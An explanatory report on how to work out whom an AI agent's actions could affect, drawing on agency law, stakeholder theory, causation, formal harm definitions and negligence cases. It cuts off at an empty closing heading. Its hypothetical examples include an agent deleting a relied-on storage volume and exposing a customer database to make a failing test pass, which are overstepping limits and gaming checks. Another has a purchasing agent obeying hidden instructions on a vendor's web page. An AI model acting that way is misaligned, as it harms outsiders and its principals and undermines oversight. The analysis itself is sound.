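# Deciding whom an AI agent's actions could affect

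## What counts as an action and as an affected party

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, with limited supervision. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers and book travel. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that such a task can affect people other than the person who assigned it. For example, a change to shared code may alter a colleague's work, and a booking agent may cancel another passenger's trip. Before the agent acts, somebody has to work out which people, organisations and computer systems to consider.

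The vocabulary for deciding whom an action could affect comes from several fields. Lawyers speak of principals, agents and third parties, and management theorists speak of stakeholders. People draw the boundary around an action in different places depending on which terms they use.

### Agents, tools and actions

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy, gives a similar list, in which an agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy and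 uses tools as needed.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, emphasize that an agent changes the state of its environment, which is the feature that matters most for outsiders. If a chatbot writes a bad itinerary, it does limited harm until a person reads it and acts on it, whereas an agent books the flights itself. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, make the same distinction between describing an action and performing it.

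A language model by itself produces only text. A tool is software that the model can call to do something else, such as write a file, query a database or make a payment. The model writes a request, and the software around it, which Shi and DiFranzo call the harness, determines whether the request goes through. The model then receives the result and picks the next step. Shapira and colleagues gave their experimental agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a shell (a window for typing commands to the computer), with no restrictions on tool use. An agent with these tools can reach many people.

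An action is a tool call that the harness carries out, or a run of such calls that together produce one change. Plans and drafts are not actions until something executes them. Engineers commonly separate actions that write from actions that only read, and Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a read-only step may need no interruption while a state-changing one may need confirmation first. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it does not separate actions that affect others from those that don't. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that, without writing anything, sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for other users. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

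IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. Action-space limits whom the agent could affect, while autonomy influences whether a person will notice in time. An agent whose only tools run in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, can affect nobody outside it. For an agent that operates a browser and a desktop as a person would, there is no short list of permitted actions that shows whom it could affect.

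### Principals and third parties

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. The word comes from the law of agency, which governs one person acting for another. Riedl and Desai quote the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, under which the relationship arises when the principal assents to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The analogy to AI agents is limited because software does not consent and courts cannot fine it.

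An AI agent often has several principals. Anthropic names itself, the operators who build products on its Claude models, and the end users as principals. The Decoder, a news site, explains the term as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Principals' interests can differ. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller.

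An affected party is a person, organisation or system whose condition an action changes or could change. Principals can be affected parties too, like the user who overpaid by $25. A third party is an affected party that is not one of the agent's principals.

Lawyers use "third party" more narrowly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the usual definition of agency as the capacity of one person "to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. These third parties are mostly people who deal with the agent, such as a seller who accepts its order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law involves three players, not two, and that its contract rules depend on what the third party knows about the relationship between principal and agent. Agency law also covers the principal's liability for wrongs the agent commits, which can involve people who never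 agreed to anything. But rules about what a third party knows offer little to a colleague who never dealt with the agent and whose code breaks overnight.

Computer scientists have done less with the idea. Riedl and Desai argue that the field's standard model includes only a programmer or user and an agent. Shapira and colleagues divide the people around an agent into its owner, who has administrative control, and non-owners, who interact with the agent without that authority. This definition again depends on contact, which is the wrong criterion for judging a deletion because the people who lose most may never have interacted with the agent.

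### Why "stakeholder" is too wide

In the 1984 management textbook *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*, R. Edward Freeman defined an organisation's stakeholders as the individuals and groups that can influence whether it achieves its objectives, or that its pursuit of them affects. Under this definition, a stakeholder needs no contact or contract with the organisation. Freeman credits the Stanford Research Institute with the term, but researchers in business schools and later in AI took up his definition.

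A definition that counts anyone who can affect an organisation, or is affected by its objectives, includes far too many people when applied to a single action. The first part covers competitors, regulators and burglars, whether or not anything happens to them. Someone about to delete a file may have good reason to consider burglars as a threat, but the deletion is unlikely to hurt them. The second part covers everyone affected by the organisation's objectives as a whole. A software company's objectives affect its landlord, its rivals and the families of its staff, but what happens to a particular file matters to almost none of them.

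The broad definition of a stakeholder suited its original purpose. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) recalls developing the concept with James Emshoff in 1977 and 1978 for an executive course at the telephone company AT&T. They took the viewpoint of senior managers, who needed an explicit strategy for dealing with a group if it could affect the firm, or if the firm could affect it and it could reciprocate. Because strategies run for years, Freeman wants managers to balance stakeholders' interests over time. A firm can make good next year what suppliers lose this year, but nobody can make good the loss of an archive that no longer exists.

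The condition about reciprocating creates a different problem, because it makes the list too short. A patient whose old X-rays are deleted can do very little to the software company responsible, so a manager might decide that the patient needs no strategy. Someone judging the deletion would want the patient to count. Part of Freeman's approach still applies, since he summarizes his argument as starting from the premise that, whatever your purpose, you must take into account the effects of your actions on others. The term "affected party" keeps that premise but excludes people who can affect the actor without being affected themselves.

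Other writers have tried to divide or narrow the term "stakeholder". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) presents the wide definition alongside a narrow one, which counts only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. The narrow definition would exclude nearly every outsider. The paper also describes a common division between primary stakeholders, whom a system affects clearly and directly, and secondary stakeholders, whose relation to it is less clear. It borrows the term "indirect stakeholders" from design research for people whom a system can affect though they never use it. The passenger with the cancelled trip fits that description well, but so do many other people, and Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once an AI system faces the public. Their own cases include striking Hollywood writers and protesting Reddit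 moderators, whose grievance is with the conduct of a whole industry and whom no single action by one system would identify as affected parties.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies the networks of suppliers behind AI products. It limits stakeholders to those "having something at risk" and repeats an older warning against weaving "a basket big enough to hold" all the world's misery. It draws the main boundary by whether an interaction actually affects the parties and what claims they can reasonably make on each other. It also gives weight to a stakeholder's power, which helps predict who will obtain a remedy but is a poor guide to whom one should avoid harming.

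Their boundary is close to what a decision about one action needs, but it has to be amended. People can establish whether something "actually affects" a party only after the action. Before it, the test has to be whether a careful actor could foresee the effect and whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### People, organisations and systems

People have interests of their own in their health, money, privacy and time, so a patient's missing record counts whether or not anyone else depends on that patient.

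Organisations have legal and financial interests, such as fulfilling contracts, keeping required records and earning revenue. These are separate from the interests of the people they serve, so an assessor who lists only "the customer" treats two parties as one. For example, if a clinic loses a treatment history, the clinic may face action from a regulator and the patient may get the wrong treatment, and compensating the clinic does not help the patient.

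Systems are databases, servers, online services and other agents, and they usually matter because someone relies on them. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in its summary of the Singapore framework, lists disruption to connected systems as a separate risk. Its examples are an agent that deletes a production codebase (the code behind a live product) and an agent that overwhelms outside systems with requests. Both are serious because people and firms depend on those systems, whereas deleting an abandoned test server may harm nobody.

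Systems still belong on the list because they may be the only visible trace of the people who depend on them. For example, an agent that inspects a cloud account finds machine names, access logs and configuration files, but it may find no mention of the patients who depend on the system.

Hopkins and colleagues sort the harms that AI supply chains cause under similar headings (individuals, organisations and systems) because people experience, attribute and address a harm differently at each scale.

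Schemes differ in how they treat animals and ecosystems. Hopkins and colleagues count environmental effects among the mechanisms of harm. Freeman's definition mentions only groups and individuals, and leaves open whether a herd or a river could be either. The difference matters little when an agent is tidying a calendar, but it would matter if the agent scheduled pesticide spraying.

### Omission and over-inclusion

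If an assessor leaves a party off the list, harm to that party can go unseen, because no one looks for it beforehand and the injured party may not know whom to ask afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo describe an operator who holds a complete technical record of what an agent did, while the affected person has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to get it corrected. They searched 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, for clear descriptions of controls. Forty clearly showed how the agent used its tools, two showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed how anyone could contest it. The count covers only what developers and researchers publish, so undisclosed controls may exist, but outsiders cannot use a complaints procedure they don't know about.

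Even careful people can leave constraints out of an agent's instructions. Riedl and Desai note that in any sufficiently complex environment it is impractical, if not impossible, to list every constraint in advance. A manager who asks for lower costs does not also list the people the savings must not harm.

The opposite error is to list everyone. Almost any action changes something for somebody, if only by a few cents, so such a list looks much the same for a harmless deletion as for a ruinous one and gives no reason to prefer one course to another. It also tires whoever has to read it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. They would reserve human attention for changes that are consequential or hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people beyond the one who delegated the task. IMDA likewise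 regards continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale. An overlong list can also lead to omission, because a reviewer may approve it before reaching the one party that matters.

Listing an unaffected party and missing an affected one are rarely equally serious errors. Before a deletion, an unnecessary name on the list may add a few minutes of checking, but a missing name may lead to the loss of records that nobody can restore. For an agent that takes thousands of small, reversible actions a day, the time spent on unnecessary checks is the bigger problem.

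### An invented example: the storage volume

In this invented case, a firm sells appointment software to 40 dental clinics, which together have 60,000 patients. The firm tells its coding agent to cut cloud costs. The agent finds a storage volume, in effect a rented disk in a data centre, that looks unused and costs $90 a month. The volume holds the clinics' archived records, which a billing company reads once a month. A reminder service is still on the list of connected services but no longer uses the volume.

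Deleting the volume would save $1,080 a year, but whom would it affect? The firm is the agent's principal, and its instruction mentions no one else. Under Freeman's definition, the firm's stakeholders include the clinics, the patients, the billing company, the operator of the reminder service, the cloud provider that would lose the $1,080, and the firm's competitors. A list of the parties who deal with the agent might include nobody outside the firm. The technical evidence can also mislead, because the service on the list of connections no longer uses the volume, and a company that reads the volume once a month leaves no recent trace on most days.

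## Direct, indirect and downstream effects

If the agent deletes the storage volume, the clinics immediately lose their archived records. The billing company won't notice until its next monthly reading, and a patient may not be harmed until a dentist looks for an old X-ray.

A direct effect is a change that the action makes to a party or its property with no further event or choice in between. An indirect effect reaches a party through at least one further event, system or person's choice. A downstream party is one that an indirect effect reaches because the party relies on something the action changed. A party can be affected indirectly without being downstream. If a clinic leaves the firm over the lost records and signs with a competitor, the competitor gains a customer, but it never relied on the volume.

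| Party | What the deletion does | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Removes a disk it rents and ends a $90 monthly charge | Direct |
| The cloud provider | Ends the rental | Direct |
| The clinics | Destroys their archived records | Direct |
| The billing company | Makes its next monthly reading fail | Indirect, downstream |
| Patients with archived records | Leaves a dentist to treat them without their history | Indirect, downstream |
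| A competitor | May bring it a clinic that leaves the firm | Indirect, not downstream |
| The reminder service | Nothing, because it no longer uses the volume | None |

Whether an effect is direct or indirect is a poor guide to how serious it is. The direct effect on the cloud provider is worth $1,080 a year, while a patient affected only indirectly could get the wrong treatment. The distinction is more useful for planning a search. An assessor can find direct effects by asking what the action changes and whose it is, but finding indirect effects requires tracing who relies on what was changed, which takes longer and has no obvious end.

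Some cases are arguable. If the law entitles patients to a copy of their records, they lose that copy when the volume is deleted, whether or not they ever see a dentist again. The deletion then affects them both directly and indirectly.

### Four distinctions that share the same words

The definitions above count the steps in a causal chain, and the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the chain. An engineer could list a dozen events inside the provider's control software between the agent's command and the clinics' loss. A workable convention is to treat the systems that automatically carry out the command as part of the action, and to start counting at the first event outside them.

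In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, defined direct, indirect and cumulative effects for US federal agencies that had to study the effects of their projects. Its *Terminology and Index* (2010) keeps the 1978 wording. Direct effects "occur at the same time and place" as the action. Indirect effects come later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. A cumulative impact is what an action adds to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them, and it can arise from actions that are each minor.

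Time and place are better criteria for classifying the effects of a dam than those of a deletion. The disk may be a thousand miles from the firm, but the command still causes the clinics' loss directly. The Council also included foreseeability in its definition of "indirect", though it is easier to ask separately whether an effect reaches someone and whether a careful actor would expect it. The idea of a cumulative impact does apply well to agents. A thousand agents with different owners can each query a website at a tolerable rate and together make it unusable.

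None of these definitions is in force today. In 2020 the Council replaced them with a single test, which required an effect to have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the action (Council on Environmental Quality, 2021). It then restored direct, indirect and cumulative effects (Council on Environmental Quality, 2022). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind the rules, and the Council removed every version of them the next month. It made the removal final on 8 January 2026, reasoning that it may lack authority to bind other agencies without that order (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The Council's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* web page lists the old rules for reference only. The Act remains, and the law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main working framework now.

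Value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for building technology around human values, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. Ajmani and colleagues borrowed the term "indirect stakeholders" from this method. A person whose photographs somebody else's agent deletes by mistake is therefore an indirect stakeholder who suffers a direct effect. The classification also depends on the system. The clinics are direct stakeholders in the appointment software they use every day, but indirect stakeholders in the coding agent, which they may never have heard of.

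The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) distinguish three degrees of responsibility for harm. A business may cause a harm through its own activities, or contribute to it, for instance by setting a supplier deadlines that force illegal overtime. In the third case, the business did not contribute to the harm, but the harm is "directly linked" to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. Despite the word "directly", this case carries the least responsibility. The business should use its influence to prevent the harm but does not have to provide a remedy itself. Later due-diligence duties draw on the same scale.

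These grades apply to businesses and don't measure how far the injured person is from the agent's action. Suppose a patient gets the wrong treatment after the deletion. The firm may have caused that harm, the company that built the agent may have contributed to it by leaving out a warning, and the cloud provider may only be linked to it. The patient's distance from the deletion is the same whichever business is being graded.

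### When the but-for test fails

The usual way to tell whether an action affects someone is to ask whether the result would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If an agent deletes a file that a billing company would otherwise have read, the deletion affects the company. It does not affect a reminder service that would have run the same way regardless.

Suppose a booking site can handle 10,000 requests a second, and two agents with different owners each start sending 12,000 a second at the same moment. The site crashes, as it would have if either agent had acted alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the but-for test, neither agent caused the crash, so neither counts as having affected the site's customers. Oddly, if each agent had sent only 6,000 requests a second, both would count as causes, because the site could have handled either one alone.

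A related failure, preemption, comes from timing. If one agent brings the site down a second before the other's requests arrive, the first agent's owner can still point out that the site was about to crash anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it.

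Their remedy is a definition of actual causation with three conditions. First, the event and the outcome must both have happened. Second, changing the event must change the outcome, though some other facts may be held as they actually were. Third, the cause must include nothing unnecessary. In Batman's case, the fact held fixed is that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack was a cause of his death. By the same reasoning, the agent that reached the booking site first also counts as a cause.

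The case of the simultaneous agents is harder. If the second agent's traffic is held at its actual level, the site crashes even without the first agent. Only removing both agents saves the site, so under the definition the pair is the cause and each agent is part of a cause. A judge dividing up damages might want more than that, but being part of a cause should be enough for deciding whom to consider. Otherwise, each owner could ignore the site's customers by arguing that the other's agent would have crashed the site anyway.

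The question is easier for an owner before acting, because the owner does not yet know what anyone else will do. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else will overload the site, sending the traffic raises the chance of a crash from 30 to 100 per cent, so the site and its customers belong on the list.

### Two formal definitions of harm

An effect can be good or bad, and somebody designing a cautious agent mainly needs to identify the bad ones. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which is what the agent would otherwise have done:

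harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U is how well off the person is. E is the average over what could have happened under the default, given what did happen. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so gains in other cases cannot cancel these losses. To estimate harm before acting, one averages again over the action's possible outcomes.

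Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Of every 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 survivors, so their survival rates are the same. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is zero. Of the 20 patients treatment 2 kills, 10 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves 40 patients who would have died, compared with 30 for treatment 1, so both have a net gain of 30 lives.

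An agent that repairs customers' databases could show the same pattern. Two repair methods might leave the same number of databases working, even though one of them breaks some that worked before.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm from an agent's objective. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment. An assistant built to avoid risk would choose to shrink or cancel the investment over making a trade that is certain to add $10, because its objective counts market swings as effects of its own actions.

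They also prove that, if people's welfare depends at all on outcomes, any objective calculated from outcomes alone will favour needlessly harmful actions after at least one possible change in circumstances, even if developers retrain the system. The theorem does not establish how often such a change would occur in practice.

Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of welfare rather than a default action. An action harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, causes that outcome rather than a better one. The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping his own golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect them. But he arguably does harm a waiter by withholding a tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips.

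Under this distinction, deleting the storage volume harms the clinics, which can expect to keep their records. It affects the cloud provider without harming it, because the provider cannot expect the firm to keep renting a disk it doesn't want.

The choice between the two kinds of default matters if the firm has a standing procedure for deleting volumes that look idle. If following that procedure is the default action, the agent did exactly that, and the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm to every clinic. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction. The formula allows other defaults, and leaving the volume alone would be more sensible, but a firm that uses its own procedures as the default can make any of them look harmless.

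Judgments of harm also depend on which alternatives are considered. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead, eight seconds from impact. Its manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car swerves into a fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. If the only alternative was to hit the other car, the swerve harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the swerve strictly harmed him. Similarly, an agent that compares only deleting the volume with paying $90 a month forever overlooks the option of copying the records to cheaper storage before deleting it, which would spare the clinics and save most of the money.

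Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues concede that it is hard to compute in general but expect real disputes to involve few variables. Both accounts share a limit that is more important for an agent's designer. Each begins with a causal model and a measure of welfare for a particular person, whom Richens and colleagues call the user, so the formulas can show that a patient suffered harm only if somebody has already included the patient in the model.

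### When someone else makes a free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people stop tracing a cause when they reach another person's free, deliberate and informed act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die, a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. On their view, the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, even though there would have been no flames without the cigarette.

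Many of an agent's indirect effects depend on somebody else's choice, so the claim could greatly shorten the list of affected parties. Suppose a coding agent tries to get a failing test to pass by making a customer database readable by anyone on the internet. A thief finds the database and sells the contents. The thief acted freely, so on Hart and Honoré's account the thief caused the loss.

That may settle whom to blame most, but the customers are still among the people the action could affect. They lose the same data whether a thief or a software fault releases it, and databases have passwords to prevent theft. Hart and Honoré also did not think that a free choice always excuses the person who acted before it. They treated giving someone the opportunity to do harm as a separate ground of responsibility, which can apply to a person who leaves a door unlocked when guarding against burglars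 was part of the job. Courts have ruled on how far ahead such a person must look.

A party can be excluded from those counted as affected if the effect on them depends on a free choice that makes it too unlikely to expect. They are excluded because the effect is improbable, so the same would apply if it depended on an equally improbable earthquake.

Many intervening choices are not free and informed. A dentist who treats a patient without knowing that a record is missing has not chosen to take that risk. A manager who approves "delete unused volume" without learning what the volume holds has not chosen the risk either, so even by Hart and Honoré's standard, the approval does not break the causal chain from the agent's action to the clinics. If the next link in the chain is another AI agent that acts on the first one's output, their theory gives no clear reason to stop tracing effects there,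 because they wrote about human choices.

### Costs to people outside the delegation

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, such as the damage from a factory's smoke. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that agents create an "externality of action", because a firm can authorise an agent to act without consulting anyone the agent's actions affect.

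In one hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing agent is allowed to reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders with the vendor at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. Forty orders at the limit would total 2 million rupees, including an overcharge of about 333,000. The rival loses sales, and if the supplies are safety equipment, workers may be at risk.

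The manufacturer did the delegating, so Darapaneni and colleagues are wrong to include it among those who took no part in it. Only the rival and the workers are outsiders. The rival lost sales through deception. Few people would call it a harm if a rival lost sales because a purchasing agent honestly found a better price. The workers never entered the market for supplies, so their case fits the idea of an externality best.

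These costs are harder to deal with than a clerk's mistake for two reasons. First, the vendor's page, the model that followed it, the firm that let the agent place orders and the infrequent reviews all contributed to the loss, so the injured party needs a record of the whole sequence to know whom to pursue. Second, the agent places a bad order every time the page influences it, until someone intervenes, rather than just once as a clerk who misread the page would.

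Darapaneni and colleagues turn the repetition into a formula for how much human review an agent needs. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread, the expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

When β is 1.5 and harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When harm is 0.8 times that cost, it leaves about 8 per cent unreviewed. Suppose the firm loses 0.3 times the cost of a review and outsiders lose another 0.5. If the firm counts only its own losses, it will leave most orders unreviewed, even though including outsiders' losses would justify reviewing nearly all of them.

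Darapaneni and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual model and say that nobody has yet estimated its parameters. The formula also leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as the lower prices customers might get if the agent bought well. It therefore supports the claim that ignoring third parties leads to too little review, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

### Effects that pass between components

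The purchasing agent went wrong through a combination of parts: a web page, a search step, a model and a permission to buy. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that AI safety tests tend to miss such effects. They use "cascade" for the way components act on one another through their inputs and outputs, so that effects build up, weaken or cancel out.

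In one example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service reads them and flags a mental-health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan, a language model writes a response to fit it, and a remark about a bad day leads to a formal report. Each component may have done what its maker intended. The report could also include colleagues mentioned in the messages, though they never used the chatbot.

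Neumann and Singh find that most audits of language models examine either the model or the finished application. Audits of a model, or of one component such as a safety filter, usually leave the rest of the system unchanged. Audits of an application can show that something went wrong, but often not which combination of parts caused it. The model's developer, the application's developer and the user also each see only the part they control. In the chatbot example, the maker of the outside service might test its accuracy thoroughly without knowing that a positive result leads to a report on a named employee.

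Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument, with no experiment or estimate of how often cascades hurt anyone, so their statement that unintended failures become "inevitable" in such systems goes beyond their evidence. Engineers in other fields have long traced faults from part to part with methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which are easiest to apply when the parts are known in advance. But an agent may choose its tools while it works, and if it picks an unfamiliar service halfway through a task, its actions can affect people whom nobody could have listed at the start.

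## Which effects an actor should reasonably foresee

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It limits the care they owe mainly to guarding against harm that a careful person in their place would have foreseen, and it doesn't require them to list in advance everyone their actions might affect. British and American judges developed these limits to decide who could recover money after an accident, so only some of them apply when deciding whom to consider before an AI agent acts.

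### The neighbour principle

In August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. Donoghue alleged that it contained a decomposed snail, which nobody could see until she had drunk most of the bottle, and that it made her ill. Because her friend had paid, she had no contract with the café or with Stevenson, the manufacturer. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, assumed that her story, which was never proved, was true. It considered only whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a stranger who drinks its product and has no way to inspect it first. The judges held, by three votes to two, that it does.

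Lord Atkin, in the majority, looked for a general rule behind the particular duties that earlier judges had recognised. He began with the command to love your neighbour, which in law becomes a duty not to injure your neighbour, and then restricted who counts as one. A neighbour is someone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that the actor ought reasonably to have that person in mind before acting. Because the test is what the actor ought to have in mind, a manufacturer who never thought about the people who would drink its product still owes them care.

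A person could be "closely and directly" affected without being physically near. The ginger beer reached Donoghue through a café and a friend, so her injury was what people working on this subject now call an indirect effect. Lord Atkin adopted an earlier judge's example of goods that people will use at once, before they have a reasonable chance to discover a defect. The earlier judge had excluded goods if it was a matter of chance who would use them, or whether anyone would. An agent that releases an update to programs that install it automatically resembles the manufacturer, whereas one that sends the update to an engineer for review gives someone a chance to catch the fault.

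Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, saw no limit to how far liability could extend. He quoted a judge in an 1842 case about a defective coach, who had warned that if courts went one step beyond the parties to a contract, they might as well go fifty. The neighbour principle does set a limit, though a vague one that depends on the danger. The case summary *Decomposed Snail in Ginger Beer Bottle* reproduces a passage from the majority under which a person handling something inherently dangerous may owe care to people who would be too remote if the thing were safer. By that reasoning, an agent that can delete live data owes care to more people than one that can only rename files.

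### Explosion on a railway platform

New York's highest court had divided over a similar problem four years earlier. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a platform when a man carrying a small package jumped aboard a departing train. One guard pulled him in and another pushed him from behind. The package, which contained fireworks wrapped in newspaper, fell on the rails and exploded. Some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Palsgraf. According to the encyclopedia entry *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company*, a rush of people may have knocked the scales over, and Palsgraf won $6,000 at first.

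In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, overturned the award. He held that carelessness is always towards particular people, and that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Driving fast through a crowded street is careless because of the people in it, while the same speed on a racecourse may wrong nobody. Nothing about the parcel suggested danger to a woman so far away. Cardozo reasoned that even if the guard had thrown it down on purpose, he would not have appeared to threaten her.

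When Palsgraf asked for a rehearing, the New York Court of Appeals replied that even if she had stood nearer, no one could reasonably have foreseen an injury from a package not known to hold explosives, so her distance did not decide the case. Cardozo did not require a person to foresee exactly how an accident would happen. If the guard had known about the fireworks, it would not have mattered that the harm came from falling scales instead of the blast.

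Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large. In his view, someone whose act unreasonably endangers anybody should be liable to anyone it injures, up to a limit that courts set by "a rough sense of justice". He listed considerations that help courts set the limit, including whether the act was a substantial factor in the injury, how many other causes intervened, how far away the injury was in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen it. He admitted that the limit was uncertain and called setting it "practical politics".

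The two judges also started from different moments, Cardozo from the push, when the parcel looked harmless, and Andrews from the explosion, after which an injury some thirty feet away is no surprise. An agent about to delete a disk that looks empty is in the guard's position and cannot fairly be judged as if it knew the contents. But before acting, it can usefully adopt Andrews's starting point by supposing that the disk does hold something and asking who would suffer from the deletion. In the example of the appointment-software firm, an agent that asked this would quickly think of the clinics, even while the disk still looked idle.

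The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to act than it did to Palsgraf, because both judges would call an act careless if it is too dangerous to one foreseeable person. They differ only over who else may sue. An agent that has found that 40 clinics rely on a disk already has enough reason to leave it alone, and doesn't need to identify every patient first.

### The ships on the Buffalo River

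On the night of 21 January 1959, a thaw sent ice down the Buffalo River in New York State. The ice piled up against the *MacGilvray Shiras*, a ship that the Kinsman Transit Company had moored for the winter at the Continental Grain Company's dock. A badly built mooring anchor pulled out of the ground, and the ship drifted off, struck the *Michael K. Tewksbury* and tore it loose. Both ships drifted into a city drawbridge, which its crew had not raised despite receiving a warning nearly half an hour before. The bridge collapsed, and the wreckage and the ships dammed the river, so that water and ice flooded properties almost three miles upstream.

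In *Petitions of the Kinsman Transit Company* (1964), Judge Friendly wrote for the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that Kinsman, Continental and the city all had to pay, even for the flood. In his view, the newspaper parcel had shown no sign of danger, whereas everyone knows that a loose ship on a fast river threatens whatever lies in its path. The three owed care to everyone within the ship's reach, whether or not they knew who would be hurt.

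Continental had the strongest defense, because hardly anyone building a mooring anchor would have predicted a flood upstream. Judge Friendly accepted this, and warned that tracing events step by step afterwards makes foreseeable "almost anything that has in fact occurred". He still held Continental liable, because the current, the ice and the weight of the ship were the very forces that called for a sound mooring, and they did the same general sort of damage that anyone would expect from a loose ship, though more of it. Judge Moore, dissenting in part, objected to Friendly's remark that the spread of insurance might justify extending liability further, and said courts had no power to create "a vast judicial insurance company".

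Friendly also gave an example of where he would end liability. If the fallen bridge had delayed a doctor and a patient had died, few judges would have made anyone on the river pay. The case is different when a patient gets the wrong treatment because an agent deleted a dental archive, though that harm may look equally remote. People keep treatment records to help dentists treat patients correctly, so wrong treatment is one of the dangers that make deleting them careless.

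Four years later, in *Kinsman Transit Co. v. City of Buffalo* (1968), the same court, the Second Circuit, considered losses from the blocked river. The grain company Cargill had 336,000 bushels of wheat on a ship below the bridge and could not bring it up to its elevators for about two months. It had to buy replacement wheat in the Midwest to meet its contracts and claimed about $38,000 in transport and storage costs. Another firm claimed $1,590 for equipment to unload corn from a ship stuck in the ice. Judge Kaufman accepted that such expenses were foreseeable but still refused them because the connection was "too tenuous and remote". Cargill had already recovered $9,790 for flood damage to its own buildings from the same accident.

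Kaufman compared the case to a crash in a New York tunnel at rush hour. The careless driver must pay the people injured, but probably not the thousands who arrive late for work, though anyone could have predicted the delay. Other American courts apply different rules. Some bar all claims for lost contracts without physical damage, while New Jersey's Supreme Court in 1985 let People Express Airlines sue over business it lost when a chemical leak forced it out of its terminal.

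This limit should not carry over to an agent's decisions. It protects a careless person from ruinous claims, but it doesn't justify ignoring a predictable delay to thousands of people that is easy to avoid. If the billing company's monthly run fails because the archive is gone, a court might refuse the company compensation, but a careful actor would still have considered the effect on the company.

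### How much searching is enough

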